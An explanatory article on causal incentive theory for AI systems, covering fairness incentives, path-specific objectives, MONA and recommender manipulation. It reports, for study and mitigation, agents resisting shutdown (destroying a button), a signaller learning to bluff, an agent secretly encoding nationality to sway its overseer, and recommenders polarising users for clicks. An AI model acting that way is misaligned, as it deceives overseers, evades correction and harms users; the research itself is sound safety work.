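An observation can improve a prediction only if it carries information about the utility that the system lacks. The standard graphical test for this is d-separation, which considers paths that run along arrows in either direction because a cause and its effect each carry information about the other. For example, rain makes a pavement wet, so a wet pavement is evidence of rain.

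In the farmer's sprinkler example, learning how much it rained closes the chain season → rain → slippery, because knowing the season then doesn't help the farmer further by that route. Learning the season also closes the fork sprinkler ← season → rain. Where two arrows meet, as in sprinkler → slippery ← rain, the path is instead closed until somebody learns that the pavement is slippery, or learns something that the slipperiness influences. After that, finding that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is closed. They are then independent, given that set, in every model with that graph.

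An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. In the grade example, gender is nonrequisite. Its path through the predicted grade to accuracy is blocked because the predicted grade is known. Its other path goes to the predicted grade, back along the arrow from high school, and then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Knowing the predicted grade opens this path where the two arrows meet, but high school is also known and blocks it. High school is requisite because nothing known lies on its path through education and the actual grade to accuracy.

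The minimal reduction is the diagram that remains when we delete the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision. Here, that removes only the arrow from gender. Some optimal policy always fits the reduced diagram. For example, any optimal predictor that uses gender could instead treat every applicant as though they had the same gender, and it would lose no accuracy because gender carries no information about grades.

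### When training rewards unfairness

A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable, with the policy held fixed, would change the decision in some circumstances. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Such an incentive can be desirable, as when designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but it is a concern when the variable is race.

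Suppose, as in the invented admissions example, that an applicant's group determines whether they attend school D = 0 or D = 2, and that the average grade at school D is 50 + 3D. A predictor that minimises squared error must predict 50 for the first school and 56 for the second. Changing an applicant's group therefore changes their school, which changes the prediction by 6. Every optimal predictor responds this way, so the group has a response incentive even though it is not an input to the predictor.

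A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. Race meets this condition, since a directed path runs from it through high school to the decision, but gender does not because the reduction removed its only arrow.

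They also prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. If it has none, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is counterfactually fair. The converse is harder to prove because policies can randomise. For example, a policy could accept applicants from one school when a coin lands heads and from the other when it lands tails. Everybody has a 50% chance, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but changing an applicant's race could change their school and therefore the decision for the same coin toss.

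The proof therefore replaces any fair optimal policy with one that does not randomise. For each possible record, the new policy always picks the first, in a fixed order, of the decisions that the old one might have made. It is still optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. Counterfactual fairness means that the set of possible decisions is the same for a person's actual record and the record they would have had with a different value of the attribute. Changing the attribute therefore no longer changes the decision, so the attribute has no response incentive.

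The theorem is more precise than the lemma of Kusner and colleagues, which shows only where unfairness is possible. Race and gender are both upstream of the predicted grade, so a predictor could discriminate by either, but training for accuracy rewards only discrimination by race.

Removing high school from the predictor's inputs ends the incentive, because no path from race then reaches the prediction. In this small diagram, it also makes the predictor useless. Gender is the only input left and carries no information about grades, so the most accurate prediction is the same for everyone. A real predictor would have other inputs, but any useful input that race influences would bring the incentive back.

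Removing the school from the predictor's inputs also makes race more useful for predicting grades. When the school is an input, race adds no information about grades. Without the school, race is evidence about an applicant's education, so an accurate predictor would use race or any proxy for it among its inputs. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking how much a predictor would gain from having the attribute as an input, a quantity called value of information, to catch such leaks early.

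### Predictions less fair than their labels

A predictor that reproduces an existing gap between groups differs from one that widens it. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare a system's predictions Ŷ with its labels Y, the outcomes it learns to predict. Their measure, introduced total variation, is the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average labels:

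|E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|.

In one example, a model predicts from job applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among the women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model that minimises squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which reproduces that gap. A model scored on how often its pass-or-fail predictions are right does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap in predicted pass rates is then 0.6, of which training has introduced 0.588.

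Minimising squared error can still produce a gap between groups that is absent from the labels. In another example, a model predicts the result of a final music test from an initial test. The final test is fair, and men and women pass it at the same rate. The initial test is biased, because 10% of women with high aptitude fail it but no men with high aptitude do. If the model uses only the initial result and minimises squared error, its average prediction is 0.04 higher for men than for women.

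Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving the model the sensitive attribute removes the incentive to introduce a gap, for squared error and any other score that is optimised by predicting the expected label. A model that knows an applicant is a woman can correct for the bias in the initial test, as the insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example did for car colour. The guarantee covers only group averages. In the music example, predictions rise from 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test, but fall from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed it. The guarantee also fails if an institution uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions, because small differences can again become large ones.

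The path-specific version compares the attribute's effect on the prediction along chosen paths with its effect on the label along the corresponding paths. Suppose human reviewers score CVs, and maths and statistics degrees are each worth 5 points. The reviewers unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model trained to minimise squared error using only the degree gives mathematicians 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. Gender has no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, but it has an effect of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on the model's scores, because being a man makes a maths degree 60 percentage points more likely.

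The overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so a check on the total would suggest an improvement. An auditor who accepts any influence through the degree would also clear the model, although the degree now carries the reviewers' bias. This is a problem for the correction methods of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa and Gillam, which do not change the accepted paths. Ashurst and colleagues warn that constraining an unfair path can shift its effect onto a path accepted as fair.

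### Learning decisions under path constraints

A designer can also change what counts as the best policy. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) extends Nabi and Shpitser's constrained fitting from predictions to decisions. Its example is a child-abuse hotline, where screeners decide for each call whether to send a caseworker. Race should not influence that decision directly, but its influence through facts about the family that predict abuse may be acceptable. Race should also not influence whether the child is later separated from the family, either directly or through the hotline's decision.

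As in the prediction method, they fit a fair world, here one in which race affects decisions and outcomes only through the permitted facts. They constrain only the fitted models of race and of those facts. The decision rule is unconstrained, so the search for a good policy can go ahead as usual. The way outcomes follow from decisions, which a child-protection agency does not control, is also unconstrained. They prove that the forbidden effects remain zero in the fair world for any decision rule and however outcomes respond.

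New calls raise the same difficulty as new applicants did, so the policy averages over a family's race and the permitted facts or replaces them with simulated values. This is a serious drawback for a hotline, because the policy does not use the facts whose relevance justified the exception. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge the loss of information and leave open how to avoid it in general.

On simulated data with two successive decisions, the constraint lowered the expected outcome from 7.22 to 6.10 with one learning method and from 7.62 to 6.27 with another. Both constrained policies still did better than the decisions in the data, which had an average outcome of 4.82.

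They also tested the approach on 5,278 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The data don't measure how good each decision was, so they defined their own scores. Detaining someone scores −1, releasing someone who does not reoffend scores 1, and releasing someone who does scores −θ. Detention therefore scores better on average when the chance of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is two thirds at θ = 2 and one half at θ = 3. For most values of θ, the constrained policy narrowed the racial gap in detention but did not close it, because they allowed race to affect the decision through prior convictions. Above θ = 3, however, both the constrained and unconstrained policies detained more people than the recorded COMPAS scores implied. A path constraint limits how race affects the decision, but it does not remove the objective's other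 effects, such as this higher rate of detention.

*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects that the method requires complex counterfactual calculations, treats race as something one could manipulate, and does not constrain how outcomes are distributed between groups. It focuses instead on what an institution can achieve with the actions available to it.

Later work deals with repeated decisions, where one decision changes the situation for the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites the training records before training an ordinary learning algorithm on them. It estimates what each person's circumstances and rewards would have been in another group by matching ranks, so someone at the 70th percentile of one group receives the value at the 70th percentile of the other. These estimates are correct only if people would have kept their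 rank, an assumption that Silva showed no data can confirm.

### What a system gains by influencing

For the recommender, the relevant paths lead out of the decision, rather than into it as in fairness. Whether training rewards the system for influencing the user's opinions depends on how many clicks its recommendations produce by changing those opinions.

Let U be the utility and X a variable, and let X(d) be the value X would take under decision d. The nested counterfactual U(X(d)) is the utility if X took that value while everything else followed the decision that the policy actually makes. Given observations c, X has an instrumental control incentive if every optimal policy satisfies

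E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

for some alternative decision d. In Pearl's terms, the decision has a natural indirect effect on utility through X. In a later post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the system two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility.

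Suppose that P is 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, that the user's opinion O equals P, and that clicks are 3 + P + 2O. Political posts get 6 clicks and apolitical posts get 3, so the optimal policy shows political posts. If political posts left the user's opinion as apolitical posts would have, they would get only 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 clicks. The other two clicks come through the user's opinion, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive. If clicks were only 3 + P, political posts would change opinions just as much, but there would be no instrumental control incentive because the change would add no clicks. Such side effects fall under a different concept, the impact incentive.

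An instrumental control incentive does not establish that a recommender shows political posts because they change opinions. If clicks are 3 + P + 2O, it would show them even if it had no influence on opinions, because they would still earn one more click than apolitical posts. If clicks are 3 − P + 2O, political posts earn 4 and apolitical posts earn 3, but only because political posts change opinions. If opinions would change whichever posts were shown, apolitical posts would do better, with 5. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) relates the stronger idea, that the effect on opinions is the reason for the choice, to definitions of intent. This stronger idea has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive.

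For that test, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, one of two things must be true:

1. No directed path runs from the decision to X. Then X(d) equals X for every d, so putting X(d) in place of X changes nothing.
2. No directed path runs from X to the utility. Then giving X another value leaves the utility as it was.

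In both cases U(X(d)) equals U for every setting of the unmodelled factors, so the two expectations are equal and no model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof of the converse uses a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it has under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

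In the recommender's diagram, posts → influenced opinions → clicks is such a path, so the diagram allows for an incentive to influence the user's opinions. The incentive might arise, for example, because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Clicks also meet the condition, as the designers intend. The user's earlier opinions do not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though a recommender able to change them might get more clicks. Path-specific objectives aim to remove the incentive to influence opinions while keeping the incentive to get clicks.

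### What it means for a diagram to admit an incentive

An arrow in a causal graph means only that an influence is possible. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. So if the path that an incentive requires is missing, no model with that diagram has the incentive. If the path is present, some models with that diagram have the incentive and others don't, so no rule that uses only the diagram can show whether the real system has it.

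Suppose the grade predictor outputs only pass or fail, and 90% of students from one school pass and 70% from the other. The most accurate predictor predicts a pass for everyone, so race has no response incentive, although the diagram still contains the path through high school. If the second school's pass rate fell to 45%, the most accurate predictor would predict a fail for all its students and the incentive would appear, with no change to the diagram.

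To test how often a gap actually appears, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met their graphical condition for an introduced gap. The gap exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models when the score counted right and wrong answers, and in 16% with better-behaved scores such as squared error. Real systems are not random draws, so these figures are at most a rough guide, but they show that the criterion can often give a false alarm.

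The diagram also doesn't show how large an effect is. The arrows would be the same whether opinions accounted for a third of a recommender's clicks or one in a million. Carey notes that measuring this requires detailed knowledge of how strongly the variables influence one another, and that someone with enough experimental data could calculate properties such as counterfactual fairness directly. The criteria are most useful before a system is built, when its designers know what it will observe and maximise but have no data on its behaviour.

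Whether a diagram rules out an incentive also depends on which part of the system counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the reward as the utility, a path runs from the action through the next state of the environment to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive on that state. We could instead draw only the component that picks the highest estimate, with the estimate as its utility. The next state then lies on no path to the utility, so the criterion rules the incentive out. The program is the same either way, and its influence on the environment may be just as finely tuned to earning reward.

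## How does a path-specific objective work?

An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable if no directed path runs from its decision through that variable to the reward. Designers usually can't remove such a path from the world, because posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove it from the calculation that scores the agent's actions during training. The agent's posts still change opinions, but its scores leave out any reward that comes from changing them.

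### Delicate and robust state

Anyone who trains an agent by reward has to put a value on outcomes, and some outcomes are easier to value than others. A company that runs a recommender may know exactly what it pays for bandwidth and can subtract the cost of what the system uses from its reward, but it would struggle to write down which political opinions its users should hold.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). They call the rest robust, and the agent may freely earn reward through it. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not remove the incentive to influence it, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more of them by changing users' opinions.

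They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- Its values may have no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with people's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly. Most work on learning rewards from human feedback tries to solve this problem directly.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that alters the device may also remove the penalty for altering it.
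- The law may forbid the reward. An agent that trades shares and earns reward for moving the market price may be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may want a division of labour. One agent's performance measure may be an input to another agent, or the system may resemble a court, where judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Here, an agent deliberately influences a variable if it has an incentive to influence it and does so, whatever algorithm the agent runs. Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only if its non-deliberate influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

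### An earlier version with one channel

The idea goes back to a forum post by Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits it to the AI researcher Chris Olah. The channel might be the source code that computes an AI's reward. An AI that ignored its effect on that code would gain nothing by rewriting it.

Let A be the AI's action, B the channel, C the outcome and U(C) its utility. Taylor scores a distribution over actions, d′, with two separate draws of the action. The first draw, from a distribution d, determines only the channel. The second, from d′, determines everything else:

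v(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here do(A) means an intervention that sets the action to A. The AI's distribution d is optimal if no other distribution scores higher than d when d supplies the channel. The AI's own behaviour thus provides the baseline, but no single choice of action can affect the baseline.

Taylor illustrates this with an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The channel is whether the button gets pressed.

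| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed | Utility in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets a utility of 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying the button is never the best choice, because some other action scores higher whether or not the button is pressed. But no single action is optimal. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, and shutting down would have scored higher. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would have scored higher. The only solution is to do each half the time, which gives both actions a score of 5. The AI's actual utility is then always 0, because it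 makes paperclips only when somebody will press the button and shuts down only when nobody will.

A commenter on the post pointed out another oddity. Suppose a coin toss decides whether somebody will press a button. The AI sees the coin, then makes either a paperclip, worth 2 if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 1 if it is not. Under Taylor's rule, the AI makes paperclips whatever the coin shows, because the formula draws the state of the button afresh, independently of the coin. This earns 1 on average, while matching the product to the coin would earn 1.5. The path-specific objective avoids this problem because a nested counterfactual keeps the unmodelled factors, including the coin, the same throughout the calculation.

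### The objective and its proof

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly, using a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step the agent observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They split the state at step t into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. S, Z and the action can each influence the reward and both parts of the next state.

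To score an action at step t, they first assume that the agent will choose its later actions by the policy it currently expects to follow. This leaves one decision to analyse. They then pick a default action ā. Let U(a, Z(ā)) be the total reward if the agent takes action a but the delicate state at every later step is what it would have been under ā. The path-specific objective for a is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

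The second term is the total reward under the default action, which is the same for every action the agent considers, so the action that maximizes the objective also maximizes U(a, Z(ā)). Up to a constant, the objective is the ordinary return computed with the delicate state set to what it would have been under the default action (their Proposition 1).

In the earlier example, where clicks are 3 − P + 2O, an ordinary agent shows political posts. They earn 4 clicks, compared with 3 for apolitical posts, only because they change the user's opinion. Under a path-specific objective with apolitical posts as the default, the opinion O stays at 0 in the calculation. Political posts then score 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 and apolitical posts still score 3, so the agent shows apolitical posts.

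The proof alters the causal graph as follows.

1. From step t onwards, delete the arrows from the action to the next delicate state and from the robust state to the next delicate state.
2. By Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, each function that loses an arrow receives, in its place, the value that the arrow would have carried under ā. The delicate state therefore develops exactly as it would have under ā.
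3. The total effect of a in the altered model is then U(a, Z(ā)) minus the return under the default, which is the objective.
4. In the altered graph, no directed path leads from the action to any later delicate state. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Cutting only the arrow from the action to the delicate state would still let the action affect that state indirectly. For example, a recommender could change the platform's mix of users, which is a robust variable, and the new mix could then shift opinions. The arrows out of the delicate state stay in place, so the agent can still observe a user's interests and earn reward by choosing posts that match them.

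*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results but cannot control whether students fall ill. A path-specific objective treats the delicate state like the students' health in this example. The state still affects the agent's reward, but the agent's actions cannot change the values used to calculate that reward.

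The theorem applies to the altered model because that is where the agent's policy is optimal. In the real environment the deleted arrows still exist, so the agent may change the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else.

A more familiar way to protect users' preferences is to penalise the agent for moving those preferences away from a baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that such a penalty also creates a control incentive. A recommender that loses reward whenever its users' preferences change has a reason to keep them from developing new interests. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to cause or prevent such changes.

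### Training, step by step

The proposition turns the objective into a training procedure:

1. Draw the causal graph and mark the delicate parts of the state.
2. Choose a default, for example a policy that the designers trust.
3. From the current state, predict how the delicate state would develop under the default.
4. For a candidate action, simulate the robust states and rewards that would follow. Use the predicted delicate state wherever a function needs it, and let the agent's current policy choose the later actions.
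5. Adjust the policy towards actions that earn more in this simulation, and repeat from step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 need a model of the environment, because experiments alone cannot in general reveal path-specific effects that extend beyond one step. Both steps also need information about the delicate state. The designers can still compute the objective when the agent observes only part of that state, if they can observe the rest themselves.

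*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests the procedure on two small games. In the first, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. With ordinary training, the signaller learns to always defend, and the opponent learns to attack only those who retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by bluffing but would earn only 1 by retreating.

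Cutting the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's choice leaves the signaller with only the extra point to pursue, so it learns to retreat when weak. With these payoffs, this honest behaviour lowers its average reward from 2.9 to 2.8.

The second game shows a limitation of the method. The signaller sees a number and sends a signal, and the opponent bets on the number. All of the signaller's reward depends on the bet, and in one round in ten it earns more if the opponent bets wrongly. Cutting the path from the signal through the bet to the reward stops misleading signals from earning anything, but it does the same to truthful ones. Every policy then scores the same, and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues also tried an alternative they call shielding, which tests each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in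 both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from, and it could check every possible case only because the games are tiny.

### Filling in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
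| State baseline | What a rule predicts from the current state | The designers know how it tends to change naturally |
| Fixed state | Its current value | The designers can record it and expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. Several earlier proposals for protecting an agent's reward process are special cases of these choices.

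Whatever the method, the filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a company surveys its users every week during training and uses their latest answers as the filled-in opinions. The agent's posts affect the opinions, the opinions affect the answers and the answers affect the score, so the agent again has an incentive to influence opinions. If the filled-in value is whatever the agent's own behaviour produces, the path-specific objective becomes the ordinary one.

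The filled-in value should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because the standard proofs that training converges assume it does not. If the value does depend on the policy, every policy change also changes the baseline, much as each choice in Taylor's paperclip game made a different choice look better.

Any baseline that meets the first condition removes the incentive, but different baselines can lead to different behaviour. Suppose political posts earn 6 clicks from a polarised user and 2 from an unpolarised one, apolitical posts earn 3 from either, and political posts polarise whoever sees them. If the default is apolitical posts, the calculation assumes an unpolarised user, so the agent shows apolitical posts, which earn 3 clicks rather than 2. If the default is political posts, the calculation assumes a polarised user, so the agent shows political posts, which earn 6 clicks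 rather than 3. Proposition 1 holds in both cases. A company that used its existing recommender's feed as the default policy could therefore train a new one that polarises users just as the old one did. A fixed state would also lead the agent to show political posts to anyone who was already polarised.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which an AI system serves a person whose preferences it can change. Judging outcomes by the person's initial preferences corresponds to a fixed state. In one example, the system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If it learns Bob's preferences before he becomes one, it leaves him alone. If it learns them afterward, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies, and to draw him back to them if he later changes his mind. Updating the record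 of his preferences may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracies while he still believed them.

A baseline without the system's influence avoids locking people into their current preferences, because it includes the changes those preferences would have gone through anyway. Carroll and colleagues consider Farquhar and colleagues' approach implicitly similar. However, this baseline gives the system no reason to help people improve on the preferences they would have had without it, which may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

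Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem for both baselines. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would not pursue it without encouragement, and he would dislike the life if he became one. Under both baselines, his future is scored by his present ambition, so the best policy is to urge him to become a poet and to keep urging him after he has come to hate it.

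### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, which runs beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Earns 1 and ends the run | Earns 1 and ends the run |
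| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends the run |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. With an 11-point penalty for barging, the same behaviour would earn −1. Here a designer could add the penalty and train the agent normally. The example is an easy case so that the penalised score can measure how well the path-specific agent does when trained without the penalty.

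If the baseline is a fixed state, the objective is calculated as though the person were still on the path even after the agent barges. Taking the short path after barging therefore earns nothing, while the long path earns 1, so the agent takes the long path. Without a penalty for delay, barging first and then taking the long path would also earn 1, because the objective does not penalize pushing somebody. A small penalty for delay, during which the ice cream melts, breaks the tie in favor of going straight to the long path.

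| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. Its current position is then the river, so the calculation counts the short path as worth 10, and the agent takes it. The published averages are consistent with the agent barging by accident in about one run in twenty. Nineteen runs that earn 1 and one that earns 10 average 1.45, and one penalty of 11 in twenty runs lowers this to 0.9. An agent that always took the long path after an accident would average about 0.45 after the penalty.

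Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often what designers want. It is easiest to defend when the agent did not cause the change. If a user takes up gardening, a recommender should show gardening posts, even though it should not push people towards gardening to get clicks. In the barging case, avoiding the short path would not get the person out of the river. But most people would expect whoever knocked someone into a river to help them out, and neither the reward nor the path-specific objective gives the agent any reason to do so.

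The agent's response also depends on how often the designers update the fixed state. Here the calculation uses the person's current position at each step. If the designers kept the position from the start of the run, the agent would still assign the short path zero value after an accident and would take the long one. But it would also ignore changes it should respond to, such as the user's new interest in gardening.

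In the table, the agent that makes random mistakes collects an average reward of 1.43, while the agent that makes none collects 1. A designer who trained several path-specific agents and kept those with the highest actual reward would therefore favour agents that make mistakes, which would bring back some of the pressure that the objective removed. Selection among agents, like training, has to use the path-specific score. Farquhar and colleagues do this in their recommender experiment, where training repeatedly replaces the worst systems with copies of the best.

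### Who decides what is delicate

The objective protects only what the designers have marked as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call that choice a complicated ethical decision. In the recommender experiment, they treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust, because they assume that influencing preferences is wrong but winning loyalty with a good service is fine. A designer worried about compulsive use might mark loyalty as delicate too. The system would then no longer gain by keeping users on the platform, whether through good recommendations or by exploiting their habits.

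A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), avoids dividing up the state. It trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward of each step plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The paper uses the same theorem to show that the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whether delicate or not. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

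MONA has a condition much like the rule for baselines. The overseer's approval should not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. In one test, an agent summarises a loan application and then decides on it, and it can get more reward by secretly encoding the applicant's nationality in the summary. If the overseer judges the summary by using it to finish the task and seeing how well that goes, the encoded nationality can influence the overseer's decision too, and the agent again has a reason to encode it.

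The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only those long-term plans whose value the overseer can foresee. A path-specific objective lets the agent plan many steps ahead through the robust state, including in ways its designers would not have thought of, so mistakes about what belongs in that state matter more.

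## Do path-specific objectives keep a system from manipulating its users?

Everitt and colleagues proposed a path-specific objective for the recommender before such objectives had that name. The designers fit a model of the user's opinions, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks the frozen model predicts, so it earns reward only for clicks the user would have given with their original opinions. In the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, the user's opinions are the delicate state and the frozen model is a fixed-state baseline.

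### Cats, pandas and hypothetical clicks

Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. The user clicks a link to a cat post 50% of the time. They click a link to a panda post only 40% of the time at first, but reading one makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after it.

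| Posts | Opinions in the calculation | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | Cats do not change them | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | Change after the first click | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |
| Five about pandas | Stay as they were | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66 |

A system trained on real clicks shows pandas and gets 2.0 clicks. A system trained on hypothetical clicks shows cats, because cats score 0.97 and pandas score 0.66, so the site gets about half as many clicks. But if users clicked their first panda link 60% of the time, pandas would score 1.38, and the system would show them and change users' opinions as a side effect.

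The site's own records already contain the influence that the design should leave out, so training the frozen model on them is a problem. Suppose the site set out to show five panda posts, one after another, to each of 100 users. Forty clicked all five links, and the other 60 saw only the first and didn't click it, so the records show 200 clicks on 260 links, or 77%. A model that treats all panda links alike would use that 77%, score pandas at about 2.4, and bring back the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

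Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggested learning from data in which each user saw only one post. In this example, that recovers the correct 40%, but it discards 160 of the 260 observations, and a site can learn little about an individual's tastes from one click. Even richer records may not be enough to determine what a user would have clicked if their opinions had been different.

A frozen model also goes out of date when a user takes up something new, such as gardening. To update it, the designers would have to separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) consider this problem unsolved in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

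### What ordinary training learns

This effort is worthwhile only if ordinary training leads to manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated recommender that makes 30 suggestions to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user at first clicks left-wing posts 40% of the time and the others 10%. Following research on social media, the simulation assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan. Each right-wing post therefore makes a left-wing user more likely to click left-wing posts later, up to 75%.

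They trained the recommender with Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times on each of five users. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leanings by showing centrist and left-wing posts. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing posts, by which time they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist got mostly centrist posts, since the simulation gave the recommender no way to polarise a centrist. The recommender used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

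Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a policy exploits what they call user tampering by comparing it with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the first exploits tampering. By this test, a system that shows pandas exploits tampering, because it would have shown cats without the change of opinion.

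Manipulating users gained the recommender few clicks over a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a harmless one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a path-specific objective would have lost few clicks here, although they did not train a system with one. The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a learner will find such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

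They also explain why several remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to user manipulation. A recommender that polarises people changes how its environment responds but leaves its reward function alone, since a click counts the same before and after. The remedies assume that the hidden variable an agent might tamper with does not affect the states that follow. But a recommender's state is largely a record of clicks, which depend on the user's opinions, and without that record it could not learn which recommendations work.

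### Would a short-sighted system do?

A simpler remedy would be to reward the system only for the next click. When the panda site has one link to offer, a panda gets 0.4 expected clicks and a cat gets 0.5, so the site shows the cat. With two links, pandas get 0.8 and cats 0.75, so manipulation already yields more clicks. The conspiracy example of Carroll and colleagues has the same structure. The system loses 100 points the first time it exposes Bob to a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step.

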